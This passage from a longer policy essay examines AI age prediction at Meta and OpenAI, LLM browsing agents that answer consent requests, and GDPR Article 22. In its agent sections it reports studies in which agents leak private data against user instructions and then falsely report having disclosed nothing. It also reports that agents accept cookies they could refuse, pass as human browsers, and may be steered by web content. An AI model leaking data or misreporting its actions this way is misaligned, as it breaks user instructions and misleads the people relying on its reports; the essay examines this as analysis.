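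In January OpenAI wrote that wrongly restricted users would "always" have a fast way to restore access with a selfie. But on its help page, OpenAI guarantees verification only to adults whom an updated prediction has moved out of the adult version. Others have to check whether the option is available for their account. Because of a fault, the phone app has also been showing the option to people who cannot use it.

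Meta's and Instagram's announcements do not mention notifying people whose accounts are restricted. Instagram offers people it restricts by mistake "the option to change their settings", but Bitdefender, a security company, describes a longer procedure. The user updates her date of birth, and if Instagram still suspects that she is a minor, it may ask for an identity document or a video selfie. Meta always requires one or the other when someone whose listed age is under 18 tries to raise it above 18. For the selfie, Instagram sends an image to Yoti, whose software estimates the user's age from her facial features. Meta promises to delete identity documents within 30 days.

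| Correction route | Instagram | ChatGPT | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the setting back | Possible, but Instagram may demand proof | Not possible; the user can see her age category but not edit it | At most a date of birth |
| Selfie estimate | Yoti estimates age from an image of a video selfie | Persona takes a live selfie, where this is available | An image of her face |
| Identity document | Accepted | Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photograph with a selfie | Name, date of birth and photograph, and for ChatGPT usually a selfie too |
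| Human reviewer | None described | None described; objections go to an email address | Whatever she writes to explain the mistake |

The lack of a human reviewer matters in the assistant's case because reviewers catch a system's errors best when they have information the system lacks. Her job in a school would explain most of her suspicious behaviour, but neither company describes a way for her to explain this to someone who would consider it. Meta is relying less on people to review reports of children under 13. It has added AI models to its human review teams and says that in its tests the models were faster and more accurate than human review alone.

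OpenAI gives an email address for objections to its use of data for age prediction, but it does not say what will happen to them. The only way it offers to end the predictions is to verify one's age, so a user who doesn't want OpenAI to guess her age from her conversations has to show her face or her passport to another company.

The selfie is also least useful to the people most likely to need it. A 40-year-old whom the software mistakes for a teenager can correct the error in a minute. But adults who behave like teenagers online are probably often 18 or 19, and an estimate that is off by a year or two cannot separate them from 17-year-olds. Ortutay quotes the chief safety officer of the gaming site Roblox as saying that the typical error is one to two years for people between about 5 and 25. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* summarises the work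 of Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who points out that an estimate of 15 to 19 is useless to a platform that needs to know whether someone is 18. She adds that these systems are more likely to misjudge trans and nonbinary people, people of colour, and people whose disability affects their appearance. All of these people may have to show an identity document, which some may not have.

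Deleting identity documents quickly reduces the risk of exposure but does not remove it. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside supplier may have exposed photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users. The supplier had used the photographs to review age appeals.

### What the companies have published about accuracy

Neither company has published the share of adults whom its software wrongly restricts, which is the figure that matters most to the classroom assistant. Meta reports that its technology has placed "millions of accounts" in teen protections, but not how many of those belonged to adults. Instagram's statistic that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 stay in the protections does not measure accuracy. It is also weak evidence that those users are satisfied, because they need a parent's permission to loosen the protections.

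More is known about the opposite error. The Decoder and Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* both cite a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. The Decoder mentions 100 million weekly users under 18, so that rate would mean about 12 million minors classified as adults. The report concerned OpenAI's plan to allow erotic content for adults, which the company has since postponed, and the system may have improved.

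Evidence that age prediction mistakenly restricts adults is only anecdotal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults whom ChatGPT had put in teen mode and who saw the demand for proof of age as an invasion of privacy. In an independent test in November 2025, the Family Online Safety Institute examined OpenAI's parental controls with a simulated teenage account and found weaknesses in age assurance, but the test predated ChatGPT for Teens and did not measure how often adults are restricted.

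Meta will have to measure its errors in the United States under an August 2026 settlement of child-safety claims by most of the states. The settlement limits the "false positive rate", which it defines as the share of minors whom Meta takes for adults. In a search for minors, these errors would usually be called false negatives. Methods that Meta buys from suppliers may miss at most 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17. For Meta's own methods, the limits are 7% and 14% in the first year, then 5% and 10%. An accredited outside body must test every method each year.

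The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, notes that the agreement sets no limit on how many adults Meta may restrict by mistake (EFF, 2026). The agreement gives those adults an appeal process, which must be easy to find and lead to a timely decision with reasons. It does not require a human to decide the appeal, and these terms do not apply in the EU.

### Twenty thousand adults

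A low false-alarm rate can still affect many people. A hypothetical platform has 1,000,000 adults and 50,000 minors who have registered as adults. Its software detects 90% of the minors, or 45,000, and wrongly flags 2% of the adults, or 20,000.

| | Flagged and restricted | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Undeclared minors | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
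| Total | 65,000 | 985,000 | 1,050,000 |

The platform restricts 20,000 adults, about 31% of the 65,000 flagged accounts. The software is wrong about one adult in 50, but adults make up such a large share of the flagged accounts because they outnumber undeclared minors 20 to 1. If only 10,000 minors had registered as adults, the software would flag 9,000 of them and still flag 20,000 adults, who would then make up 69% of the flagged accounts.

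The errors would fall disproportionately on young adults. If 60,000 of the adults were aged 18 to 20 and accounted for 12,000 of the false alarms because they behave most like teenagers, the platform would restrict one in five of them, compared with fewer than one in 100 older adults. Any single count also understates how many adults are wrongly flagged if the software keeps reassessing people, as ChatGPT's does, since it may flag different adults each time.

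The platform can catch more minors by acting on weaker evidence. If that raised detection to 97% and the false-alarm rate to 4%, it would restrict 3,500 more minors and 20,000 more adults, nearly six adults for each additional minor. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. But a company penalized only for missed minors, as Meta is under the US settlement, has good reason to accept the trade-off without weighing those harms.

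Adults mistaken for minors are also probably more likely to report the error than minors mistaken for adults. An adult notices when ChatGPT refuses to continue her crime novel. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that a 16-year-old whom ChatGPT takes for an adult can verify his age to get the protections back. Few 16-year-olds will, and their parents cannot do it for them. OpenAI does give about a week's notice before it lifts the protections from someone it believes has turned 18, which at least gives a parent with a linked account time to intervene.

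### Protecting children without checking everyone

The argument for age prediction is that children lie about their age. A platform that relies on self-declared dates of birth will not apply protective settings to a 14-year-old who registered as 25, so it misses the children who wanted to avoid those settings. The European Commission made a related complaint in April 2026, in preliminary findings that Meta was failing to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram. According to Bloomberg's *EU Escalates Meta Probe for Failing to Stop Kids Signing Up* (2026), the Commission found "no effective controls" on the dates of birth that users declare. Meta announced its European expansion six days later.

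The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, recommend that platforms make children's accounts private by default and switch off features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay. The guidelines treat a self-declared age as inadequate but accept age estimation in some circumstances, if the method is accurate, non-intrusive and non-discriminatory and people can complain about a wrong result. They are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform meets its duty to protect minors. They apply to Instagram, but it is less certain that they apply to ChatGPT, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores users' content and spreads it to the public.

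Supporters can add that wrongly restricting an adult does less harm than missing a minor. The classroom assistant loses some features until she proves her age, while a 14-year-old mistaken for an adult may receive messages from strangers or take part in sexual role play. OpenAI reasons this way in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), which puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom where they conflict. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes the company's admission that asking for identity documents is "a privacy compromise for adults", though one it considers worthy.

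EFF thinks the compromise is bad. A platform has to examine everybody to find the minors, and the US settlement requires Meta to apply an age check within a year to every Instagram and Facebook user in the participating states. Adults get no new privacy protection in return. Meta must delete most of the data it collects for the checks, but it may keep the resulting label, "teen" or "adult".

EFF also doubts that the restrictions are harmless. Meta has previously applied its rules on nudity and restricted goods to posts about breast self-examination and abortion medication. Teenagers may need such information, and so may adults who were restricted by mistake and would rather go without it than upload a passport.

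Predicting age from behaviour does not make most people hand over sensitive information that ties their offline identity to their online activity, because the platform uses data it already holds and never asks for a name. EFF therefore goes too far when it argues, in a passage quoted by Ortutay, that every method does this. In the invented example, the platform never asks 980,000 adults for anything, though it still profiles them. The 20,000 it flags have to choose between the restrictions and the identity check that prediction was supposed to spare them.

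Under Article 28(3) of the Digital Services Act, platforms' duty to protect minors does not oblige them to process additional personal data to find out who is a minor. Article 20 requires platforms to have qualified staff supervise their decisions on certain complaints and bars them from leaving those decisions to software alone. If that rule covers a switch to a Teen Account, Instagram would have to provide the assistant with a human reviewer, though it does not mention one. It is uncertain whether the rule covers the switch, and whether the switch counts as a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

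Some settings can protect minors without the platform knowing anyone's age. It could block messages from strangers for every new user until the user allows them. This would protect a 14-year-old who registered as 25, and an adult could change the setting with one tap. EFF would similarly offer time limits and scheduled breaks to people of all ages. Restrictions that any user can remove work less well for sexual role play or violent content, because a teenager could remove them as easily as an adult, so some proof of age is hard to avoid in those cases.

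Alongside its guidelines, the Commission presented a blueprint for an app that lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth to the platform. Neither Meta nor OpenAI lists such an app among the ways to correct a wrong age prediction. If they accepted one, the classroom assistant could restore her settings without sending Yoti or Persona a picture of her face, although she would still have to prove her age to whoever issued the app's credential.

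## Language-model agents that answer consent requests

An agent built on a language model can read a website's consent request and the privacy policy behind it, whereas the tools that answer cookie banners never read what the website is asking for. The user gives the agent a task in ordinary words, and it opens websites, signs her up and shares her data as the task seems to require. Several browsers now include such an agent, including Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. In these browsers, according to *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), the user types an instruction into a side panel, and the assistant plans the steps, clicks the buttons and fills in the forms.

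A phone assistant predicts one kind of answer from many earlier ones, but a browsing agent has to infer from a single broad instruction what its user would accept in situations she never mentioned. *Delegation Rights* (2026) points out that a browser extension typically leaves the user to decide on and carry out each transaction, whereas an authorised agent can read, compare, fill in forms and draft messages within her account. If she is already logged in, the website may be unable to tell the agent's clicks from hers.

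The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is keen to explore agents that read cookie policies and settings and compare them with the user's preferences. Its *Innovation opportunities* cites a survey in which two in five UK adults said they never read cookie policies or settings.

### Booking a table for four

Suppose a woman asks her agent to book a quiet restaurant near her office for four people on Friday evening, and mentions that her brother is allergic to nuts. The agent finds one, but another customer takes the last slot while the agent is filling in the form, so it books elsewhere.

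| Step | Data disclosed | Terms or consent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the instruction and her calendar | The agent's provider receives both, unless the model runs on her own device | The provider's terms, which she accepted earlier |
| It searches for restaurants | A search engine receives the area, the date and the size of the party | Possibly a cookie banner |
| It opens the first booking site | The site receives her IP address, and tracking data if the agent accepts cookies | Consent to cookies, or refusal |
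| It creates an account | Her name, email address and phone number | The site's terms of use |
| It fills in the field for special requests | Her brother's allergy | Explicit consent, because this is health data |
| The booking fails | The first site keeps what it has received | She now has an account she doesn't need |
| It books through a second site | The same details and a card number | A fee if nobody turns up, and an optional box for marketing emails |
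| It invites the guests | The calendar service receives their email addresses | None |

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example. It reports on a three-day workshop where 30 experts were concerned that failed booking attempts leave lasting traces. A user who delegates a restaurant booking to an agent may not know which sites it tried, though she would have known if she had booked by hand.

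Most of these disclosures do not need her consent. A restaurant can rely on the contract to use her name and phone number, just as a pizzeria can for a delivery address. The cookies, the marketing emails and the allergy do need consent, and she can refuse the first two without losing the booking. The GDPR has no contract exception for health data, so the restaurant needs explicit consent for the allergy from her brother, who has never used the agent. Jenkins and colleagues raise this question about bystanders but do not answer it. Here, the agent could avoid the problem by requesting one nut-free meal without naming the person who needs it.

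An agent that refused everything optional could therefore book the restaurant while giving almost no consent. The woman's instruction covers what the booking requires, and nothing in it suggests that she wants a newsletter.

### How agents have behaved in tests

In practice, agents have sometimes accepted cookies they could have refused. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested three models on three cookie banners, with ten trials per model on each banner. The first banner was a footer that the agent could ignore, the second blocked the page until the agent answered, and the third used sensational and contradictory wording to press for acceptance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted all cookies in every trial of the first two banners. GPT-4o never accepted the footer, but accepted the blocking banner in eight of ten trials. None of the models accepted the third banner.

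The models thus resisted crude pressure but not the ordinary design that also wears people down. Each banner had an "accept all" button and hid "deny all" behind a settings page, which no model opened. Consent-O-Matic routinely opens such pages, so it would have done better on any banner it recognised. Newer models have replaced all three, and a clear instruction to refuse might have changed the results.

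An agent can also disclose data that no one requested. *AgentTell* (2026) studied browser agents that learned something private on one website and then revealed it on another through their actions, although the user had forbidden this and the task did not require it. For example, an agent that has read about a guest's knee operation in the user's email might search only for restaurants without stairs, and the booking site could infer that a guest has trouble walking. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final message falsely told the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information. A user who relies on that message would have no reason to check.

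Giving an agent the text of the law may not help much. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ordinary workplace requests that could be carried out lawfully or unlawfully, in areas such as data protection and consumer protection. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55.3% of runs and the worst in 38.1%. Adding the relevant legislation to Gemini's instructions made a negligible difference. The exact rates are uncertain because many of the machine-generated variations of the requests were poor. The models are also out of date.

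None of these tests measured how often an agent's answers to consent requests match what its user wants, which the phone studies tried to measure.

### The Privacy Guardian Agent

*The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes an agent specifically for consent requests. It would answer routine requests itself and refer the rest to the user. The paper does not include a user study, so nobody yet knows how well the agent would work.

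The agent starts with a profile. To avoid a long questionnaire, the user rates only her motivation to protect her privacy and her knowledge of the subject. The agent could later refine the profile using usage data stored on her device. Freiberger suggests that the agent might accept analytics cookies on news sites for an "unconcerned" user and reject third-party tracking for a "fundamentalist".

For each request, the agent then *analyses the context*. Freiberger bases this step on contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. For example, a diner expects the kitchen, but not an insurer, to learn about an allergy. The language model extracts from the privacy policy what data the service collects and why, and compares this with the user's profile, the sensitivity of the data and the urgency of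 the user's task.

In the next step, the *reliability check*, the agent has to support its interpretation with passages from the policy and estimate its certainty, for instance by testing whether it consistently reaches the same result. It also looks for contradictions, gaps and vague wording. For example, if the booking site's policy allows sharing with "partners for related purposes", the agent cannot tell who will receive the data.

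When a consent request is unclear, the agent escalates the decision to the user and explains what is unclear and why it matters to her. It also warns her when a service seems too risky even with only essential data, and suggests an alternative. It records its reasons for the decisions it makes alone, so that she can review and override those decisions.

The plan deals with several weaknesses of earlier assistants, which rarely explained their decisions or let users revoke them. The warning about risky services is useful because a consent banner never offers the option of using a different service. But, as with phone assistants that ask only when they are unsure, the user never learns when the model is confident but wrong. The model might misread a clear policy, or the company might not follow its published policy.

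The profile is an even weaker basis, because two traits are little help in predicting whether someone wants a particular restaurant chain to analyse her visits. People who describe themselves as unconcerned would get the most automatic acceptances, although some of them have probably just given up reading banners.

Freiberger acknowledges that the Guardian shares two risks with earlier assistants. Its supplier has its own interests, and it holds a sensitive profile of the user, which he wants stored locally. A newer risk is that a company could write its policy to mislead the agent.

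### Appointing software to consent

People routinely appoint others to act for them. For example, a lawyer can sign a lease for a client who is abroad. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to software in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. They argue that a delegate who exercises someone's right claims no new right, because the delegate is only the means by which that person exercises their own. Someone who may book a restaurant by hand should normally be able to have an agent book it.

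This is a good argument about access to websites, though many sites don't accept it. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one in five sites refuse an agent that declares itself as AI. Most of these refusals aren't in any published policy and stop when the agent claims to be an ordinary browser. Agents therefore have a reason to pass as people. As with banner extensions, a site then can't prove that the user herself consented. Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify themselves and sites to disclose how they treat them, which would help with both problems.

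The argument is weaker for consent than for access. A booking works if the restaurant receives it, but consent is valid only if it is specific and informed. Authorising an agent does not make the woman informed. Contract law is less demanding. Kadaboina (2026) notes in *Anumati* that under a US model law on electronic transactions, a contract made by an electronic agent binds the person it acts for even if she is unaware of it. If EU contract law led to the same result, the restaurant could charge her a no-show fee, but the consent to marketing emails that the agent gave seconds later would be invalid.

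Supporters of delegation can answer that a human representative solves this problem. In many legal systems, what a representative knows counts as known to the person she represents, so a client whose lawyer read the lease cannot easily claim to have been uninformed. An agent that reads each request could likewise be informed on its user's behalf and answer separately for each purpose. That would overcome the main objection to simple banner tools, that they accept requests nobody has read.

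But the GDPR provides for consent by someone else only for children, whose parents may give or authorise it. A lawyer also owes duties to her client and can be sued for breaking them. Software cannot owe duties or be sued, and the ICO rejects the idea of treating agents as legal entities in *Data protection and privacy risks*. If the agent's knowledge were attributed to the user, she would be bound by its misunderstandings, and nobody would be clearly answerable for them.

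A written mandate would solve part of this. *Mandato* (2026) proposes digitally signed mandates for organisations' agents, modelled on the mandate in Italian civil law, which has rules on scope, delegation, ratification and revocation. Such a document could prove that the woman authorised her agent to share her phone number with restaurants, but not that she knew about a request a site made a week later. Ratification, in which a person later approves what her agent did without authority, does not help either, because the controller must have consent before it uses the data.

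Freiberger avoids the legal question by describing the Guardian as "a decision-support tool rather than a legal proxy". The user sets up the profile, decides the important cases and can check the others later. If she confirms an acceptance after reading a fair summary, the consent is hers. But the Guardian would also accept some routine requests without asking her, and calling it decision support does not make those acceptances hers.

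The description would fit if the agent could only refuse without asking her, or repeat an answer she had already given to the same site for the same purpose. On Friday, it would refuse the cookies and the marketing, and interrupt her only once, to show her the cancellation fee before booking.

### What regulators have said about agents

Regulators have mostly considered agents that organisations use, and have said less about agents that individuals use. The ICO's January 2026 report on agentic AI is expressly not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. The ICO stresses that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data. It warns that agents may misinterpret loosely worded instructions, and that mistakes may last longer when fewer people oversee the agents. As an example of control, it describes a spending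 limit that an agent must ask permission to exceed.

The ICO intends to use its code of practice on AI and automated decisions to clarify what it expects of agents. Its consultation on draft guidance about automated decisions, ICO (2026), closed on 29 May.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published detailed guidelines on AI agents on 18 February 2026. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, calls them the first guidance this elaborate on agents from a European authority. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) warns that an agent could give consent or enter into contracts for a user by mistake or because of an attack. Web content can lead agents to approve access that the user never requested.

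The AEPD accepts that an agent may create new relationships between its user and outside services, provided the user is not mistaken about whom she is dealing with and the agent cannot give consents automatically "without some kind of control". It doesn't define that control. Elsewhere it recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as payments and sending messages, and suggests letting users set their own limits. Disclosing data is usually irreversible too, so the same reasoning would support asking the user before the agent accepts a request to share it.

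These guidelines exclude domestic use, so they would not apply to the woman's agent, though they would apply to a company whose agent books business dinners. The EDPB does not appear to have issued guidance specifically on agents. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the EDPB promised to issue joint guidelines with the European Commission during 2026 on the broader subject of how the AI Act and data protection law interact.

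*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the GDPR treats an agent as an instrument of the controller that deploys it, which determines who is liable for the processing but not whether a particular action was authorised, proportionate or reversible. This gap affects both organisations and private users. If the woman's agent accepts marketing she didn't want, the booking site is responsible for sending the emails without valid consent, but what the agent's provider owes her is much less clear.

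### Withdrawing consent from a chain of agents

Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, but that rule assumes the person knows whom to contact. The woman may not know that the first booking site exists. Suppose the second site's own agent passes her request to the restaurant's agent, which uses one service for text reminders and another for customer analysis. She has agreed to the analysis and changes her mind the next day.

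Jenkins and colleagues explain that a user's withdrawal of consent may not reach everyone. An agent further along the chain may continue because it assumes that she still consents, and companies that have already received the data may have stored them. Even if each agent forwards a withdrawal 95% of the time, it gets through four links only about 81% of the time. The ICO says that people may be unable to see exchanges between agents, which makes it hard to find out where the data went.

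The law requires some of this forwarding. In a 2022 case involving the Belgian telephone company Proximus, the Court of Justice ruled that when several controllers rely on the same consent, a person can withdraw it by contacting any one of them. That controller must then inform the others. If she also asks for erasure, Article 19 requires the controller to notify each recipient of her data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The controller must also name the recipients if she asks.

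These duties work for a telephone directory with a known list of partners, but less well when an agent selects its partners during the task and nobody keeps a list. The companies may also rely on different legal grounds. For example, the restaurant can keep the booking under its contract after she withdraws consent to the analysis, so the withdrawal has to specify which use should stop. An agent may also have copied the data into its memory or drawn conclusions from them, such as that her home is empty on Friday evenings, and deleting the booking does not remove those conclusions.

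The AEPD recommends that organisations manage consent throughout its life, so that people can change or withdraw it at any time for particular types of data, uses or recipients. It also suggests keeping lists of what each person allows and forbids. Neither measure can retrieve data from a company that ignores a withdrawal of consent, so the safest precaution is to disclose less at the start. If the agent had checked whether the restaurant had space before entering her name, the failed booking would have left almost no data behind.

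### Records of consent between agents

Many agents already access services through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give software limited access to an account. Kadaboina objects that OAuth permissions are fixed and can only be granted or denied. They can allow an agent to request a restaurant booking, but they cannot specify that the recipient may keep the user's phone number only until the meal is over, or that it must ask before sharing the number.

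*Anumati* adds three kinds of machine-readable record. The service publishes a versioned *policy document* that lists each permission, prohibition and obligation. The agent that calls the service creates a *consent record*, which must state for each clause whether the agent understood it and whether it disputes it. The agent can accept the policy, reject it or accept it in part, and the service must then block the functions that depend on disputed clauses. Before each action, the agent writes an *adherence event* that records the clause it considered, its decision and its reasons.

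Kadaboina distinguishes proof that someone accepted terms from proof that she followed them. He built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each user had accepted. The median user spent less than four seconds on the page, so the records proved that users had accepted the terms but not that they had understood them. An agent can examine every clause each time it acts.

With such records, the consent the woman's agent gave could expire if the booking site changed its policy, and the agent would have to evaluate the new version. A regulator could see which terms applied on Friday, and signatures would reveal whether anyone had altered the records later. *Mandato* describes ordinary logs as nearly worthless in a dispute because they are changeable, unsigned and incomplete.

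*Anumati* is a specification with reference code. Kadaboina used formal methods to check its logic, confirming for example that no agent can use a service without a consent record. This does not show that the records are true, because the agent writes them about itself. Kadaboina acknowledges this limit, and the false assurances in the *AgentTell* experiments are a reason to take it seriously. The records also cover whether the calling agent followed the service's terms, but the woman mostly needs to know whether the service followed them. The scheme's seven consent states do not include withdrawal, so a version for the GDPR would need to add it and send it to every later recipient.

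Detailed records of an agent's actions create a privacy risk because they also reveal much about the user's life. Jenkins and colleagues suggest keeping separate layers of records, with different access rights and retention periods. Freiberger would have the Guardian keep only general patterns of preference. That protects the user if someone gets into her device, but it would also delete the names of the companies that received her data, which she needs to withdraw her consent. A reasonable compromise would be to store a list of recipients and purposes on her own device, without the pages she visited or the messages the agent read.

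## Does Article 22 apply when software chooses privacy settings?

Suppose the restaurant-booking agent accepts a no-show fee that its user would have declined. If that acceptance is an Article 22 decision, she can ask the controller to have an employee review it, as a rejected loan applicant can. Otherwise, she has to rely on other rules.

The table below applies the conditions of Article 22 to four systems: a phone assistant that gives a pharmacy app the user's location, a browser extension that accepts cookies on a news site, a platform that moves an adult to teenage settings, and an agent that accepts a restaurant's booking terms. It also covers who the controller is, because only a controller owes the person a human review. Answers marked "settled" follow from the GDPR's text, a Court of Justice judgment or undisputed facts. Those marked "inference" extend rules made for other cases.

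| | Phone grants location | Extension accepts cookies | Platform applies teenage settings | Agent accepts terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision? | Probably, on the broad reading in SCHUFA (inference) | Doubtful if the extension only carries out the user's rule (inference) | Yes (settled) | Probably (inference) |
| Who is the controller? | Usually the company whose servers run the assistant; perhaps only the user if it runs on her phone (inference) | The site for the tracking (settled); perhaps only the user for the click (inference) | The platform (settled) | The restaurant for the booking data (settled); probably the agent's provider for the agent's own processing (inference) |
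| Is it solely automated? | Yes, unless the assistant asks her first (inference) | Yes, unless her earlier choice counts as the decision (inference) | Very probably (inference) | Yes, unless she confirms the terms (inference) |
| Is the effect legal or similarly significant? | Usually not (inference) | Usually not (inference) | Sometimes (inference) | Yes, if the contract binds her (inference) |
| Does Article 22 apply? | Rarely | Probably not | Quite possibly | Possibly, if the provider counts as the decision-maker |

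### Whose decision it is

A bank that refuses a loan makes a decision about the applicant, but a user is less naturally described as "subject to" a decision by an assistant she installed to act for her. Similarly, a standing order moves money without human involvement, but the bank is only carrying out the customer's instruction. On this view, Article 22 covers only the platform, because in the other three cases the decision is the user's own, even if the software carries it out badly.

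Article 22 requires the decision to affect the data subject, but it doesn't require the decision-maker to have opposing interests, so the text doesn't quite support such a broad exclusion. Bygrave thought that the person responsible for programming a system can remain the decision-maker behind its response, and an assistant's maker chooses the training data and the probability at which the assistant grants a request. The comparison with a standing order works for Consent-O-Matic, which sets each switch as the user specified, but it works less well for an assistant that infers from other people's choices that a user would share her location, since she never gave that instruction. The more the result depends on the maker's criteria, the stronger the case for treating it as the maker's decision about her.

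Age prediction is easier to classify because the platform applies its own criteria without the user asking it to. The EDPB's *Statement 1/2025 on Age Assurance* (2025) adds that automated decisions can occur both when someone tries to prove their age and when a service grants access. If Yoti's software estimates from a selfie that a 19-year-old is 17, and Instagram nearly always follows such estimates, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that Yoti's estimate could itself be an Article 22 decision.

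Agents make it harder to identify the controller. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says that an agent's autonomy does not relieve anyone of legal responsibility, and that a company running an agent for a business client must document whether it is a controller, a joint controller or a processor (a company that handles data on a controller's behalf). The AEPD's *Agentic artificial intelligence* recommends starting from the relationships that would exist if the organisation did the same task without an agent. If the organisation uses another company's agent, that company is normally its processor.

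A provider can act as a processor for a firm that books business dinners, but a private user may have no duties under the GDPR, which would leave the provider with no controller to act for. A provider that decides how its agent reads and stores the user's data is therefore better described as a controller itself. That makes it responsible for handling the data, but doesn't establish that the provider decided to accept the restaurant's terms.

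### What counts as a "similarly significant" effect

WP251, the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, requires an effect comparable to a legal one. A decision qualifies if it could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact on them, or, at the extreme, lead to exclusion or discrimination. The guidelines' examples concern credit, health services, jobs and education.

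Of the cases that WP251 discusses, online advertising is the closest to privacy settings. Under these guidelines, most targeted advertising has too minor an effect for Article 22 to apply. An example is a fashion shop's advertisement aimed at women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region. Article 22 can apply if the profiling is very intrusive or goes against people's expectations, or if the advertiser exploits a known vulnerability. For example, someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans may take one and fall further into debt.

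By this standard, accepting cookies on one news site is usually not significant. Letting a pharmacy app find the nearest branch is not significant for most people either, but it could be for a woman hiding from a violent former partner who has access to her account. WP251 recognises that processing with little effect on most people can seriously affect a vulnerable group. The assistant's operator usually cannot know which users are in that position, so it cannot tell in advance which permissions Article 22 covers. SCHUFA likewise cannot tell in advance which of its scores are covered.

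Two arguments could bring more permissions within the article. The first is that decisions can be significant in combination. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found Uber's matching of drivers and passengers significant because the matches together determined drivers' income. Similarly, one location reading tells a company little, but a year of them can show where someone sleeps, prays and sees a doctor. The second argument is that a decision's potential effect is enough, so a user would not have to prove that anyone had misused her location. WP251 refers to the effect a decision could have, whereas Germany's Federal Court of Justice required a third party to have actually based a decision on the score.

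Regulators have been more explicit about age checks. The EDPB wrote that fully automated age assurance can have legal effects, for example on freedom of expression, or at least affect people in a similarly significant way, depending on the content or service. It was discussing age assurance in general, so applying its statement to settings for teenagers is an inference. Being blocked by Instagram from broadcasting live would probably affect a 19-year-old significantly if she earned her living that way, but not if she had never broadcast.

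If the effect is significant, the platform needs one of the exceptions in paragraph 2. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to protect minors but does not expressly authorise automated decisions about age, so a platform would probably argue that the switch is necessary for its contract with the user. It would then have to offer human review, which neither Meta nor OpenAI describes. Under Recital 71, such decisions should not concern children, though the EDPB accepts exceptions that protect a child's welfare. A switch to safer settings may well qualify when the user really is a minor.

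### Whether consent is itself a legal effect

Consent lets a company lawfully do things it otherwise could not, such as set advertising cookies on a visitor's device. Morel and Fischer-Hübner write that consent and refusal have a "direct legal implication", unlike permissions and preferences. WP251 defines a legal effect as something that affects a person's legal rights, and losing protection against tracking seems to fit that definition.

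When an extension accepts cookies without the visitor knowing what the site asked for, her consent is invalid. The site is still not allowed to track her, so her legal position has not changed. If she made a specific and informed choice beforehand, her consent is valid, but the software has only communicated her decision. In either case, it is hard to find a decision by the software that had a legal effect.

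This reasoning has limits, because a company should not be able to escape Article 22 by pointing out that it broke another rule. If an employer's software unlawfully dismisses someone, it has still made an automated decision about her job, even if a court later declares the dismissal void. The news site may also track the visitor despite her invalid consent, which could significantly affect her in practice even if there is no legal effect.

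Article 21(5) provides a better argument against treating every automated consent as an Article 22 decision, because it expressly allows people to object by automated means. An objection to direct marketing also has a legal effect, since the company must stop. If Article 22 covered every automated privacy choice with a legal effect, a browser that sent objections would need an exception from the prohibition. The two provisions are easier to reconcile if Article 22 concerns decisions that others make about a person rather than choices she makes through a tool.

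The agent that accepts terms has the clearest legal effect of the four systems. If the contract binds the user, she owes the restaurant its no-show fee, and she can't cancel the debt by withdrawing consent.

More could be at stake if she sends the agent to find a loan. The lender's form might ask for explicit consent to a credit decision made by software alone. If the agent could give that consent, Article 22's prohibition would no longer apply, and one automated system would have authorised another to decide about her. The agent should not be able to give it, because explicit consent requires an express statement from the data subject.

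### Software that runs only on the user's device

The GDPR does not apply to an individual's purely personal or household activities. This exemption probably covers someone who runs a privacy assistant on her own device for private purposes, because otherwise she would be a controller required to provide herself with an explanation and human review, which would make little sense.

Recital 18 limits the exemption. The GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for personal processing. A company that collects usage records to improve its assistant is therefore responsible for those records, even if the phone makes every prediction itself.

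It is less certain whether a maker that never receives data can be a controller. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the Court of Justice held that the operator of a Facebook fan page was jointly responsible for processing visitors' data, although Facebook gave it only anonymous statistics. A company that changes an assistant's threshold through a software update also influences how phones process data. However, the fan page let Facebook collect visitors' data, whereas a local assistant's data stay with the user. The ruling therefore probably does not make the maker a controller.

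The exemption also depends on whose purposes the software serves. If an employer installs the same assistant on work phones, the employer is the controller even if no data leave the phones. The AEPD treats fully local agents as the simplest case for an organisation because no outside provider shares responsibility. Even private use can fall outside the exemption. In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a man's home security camera was not a purely personal matter because it also filmed the public street. An agent that sends a friend's details to several companies could raise a similar question.

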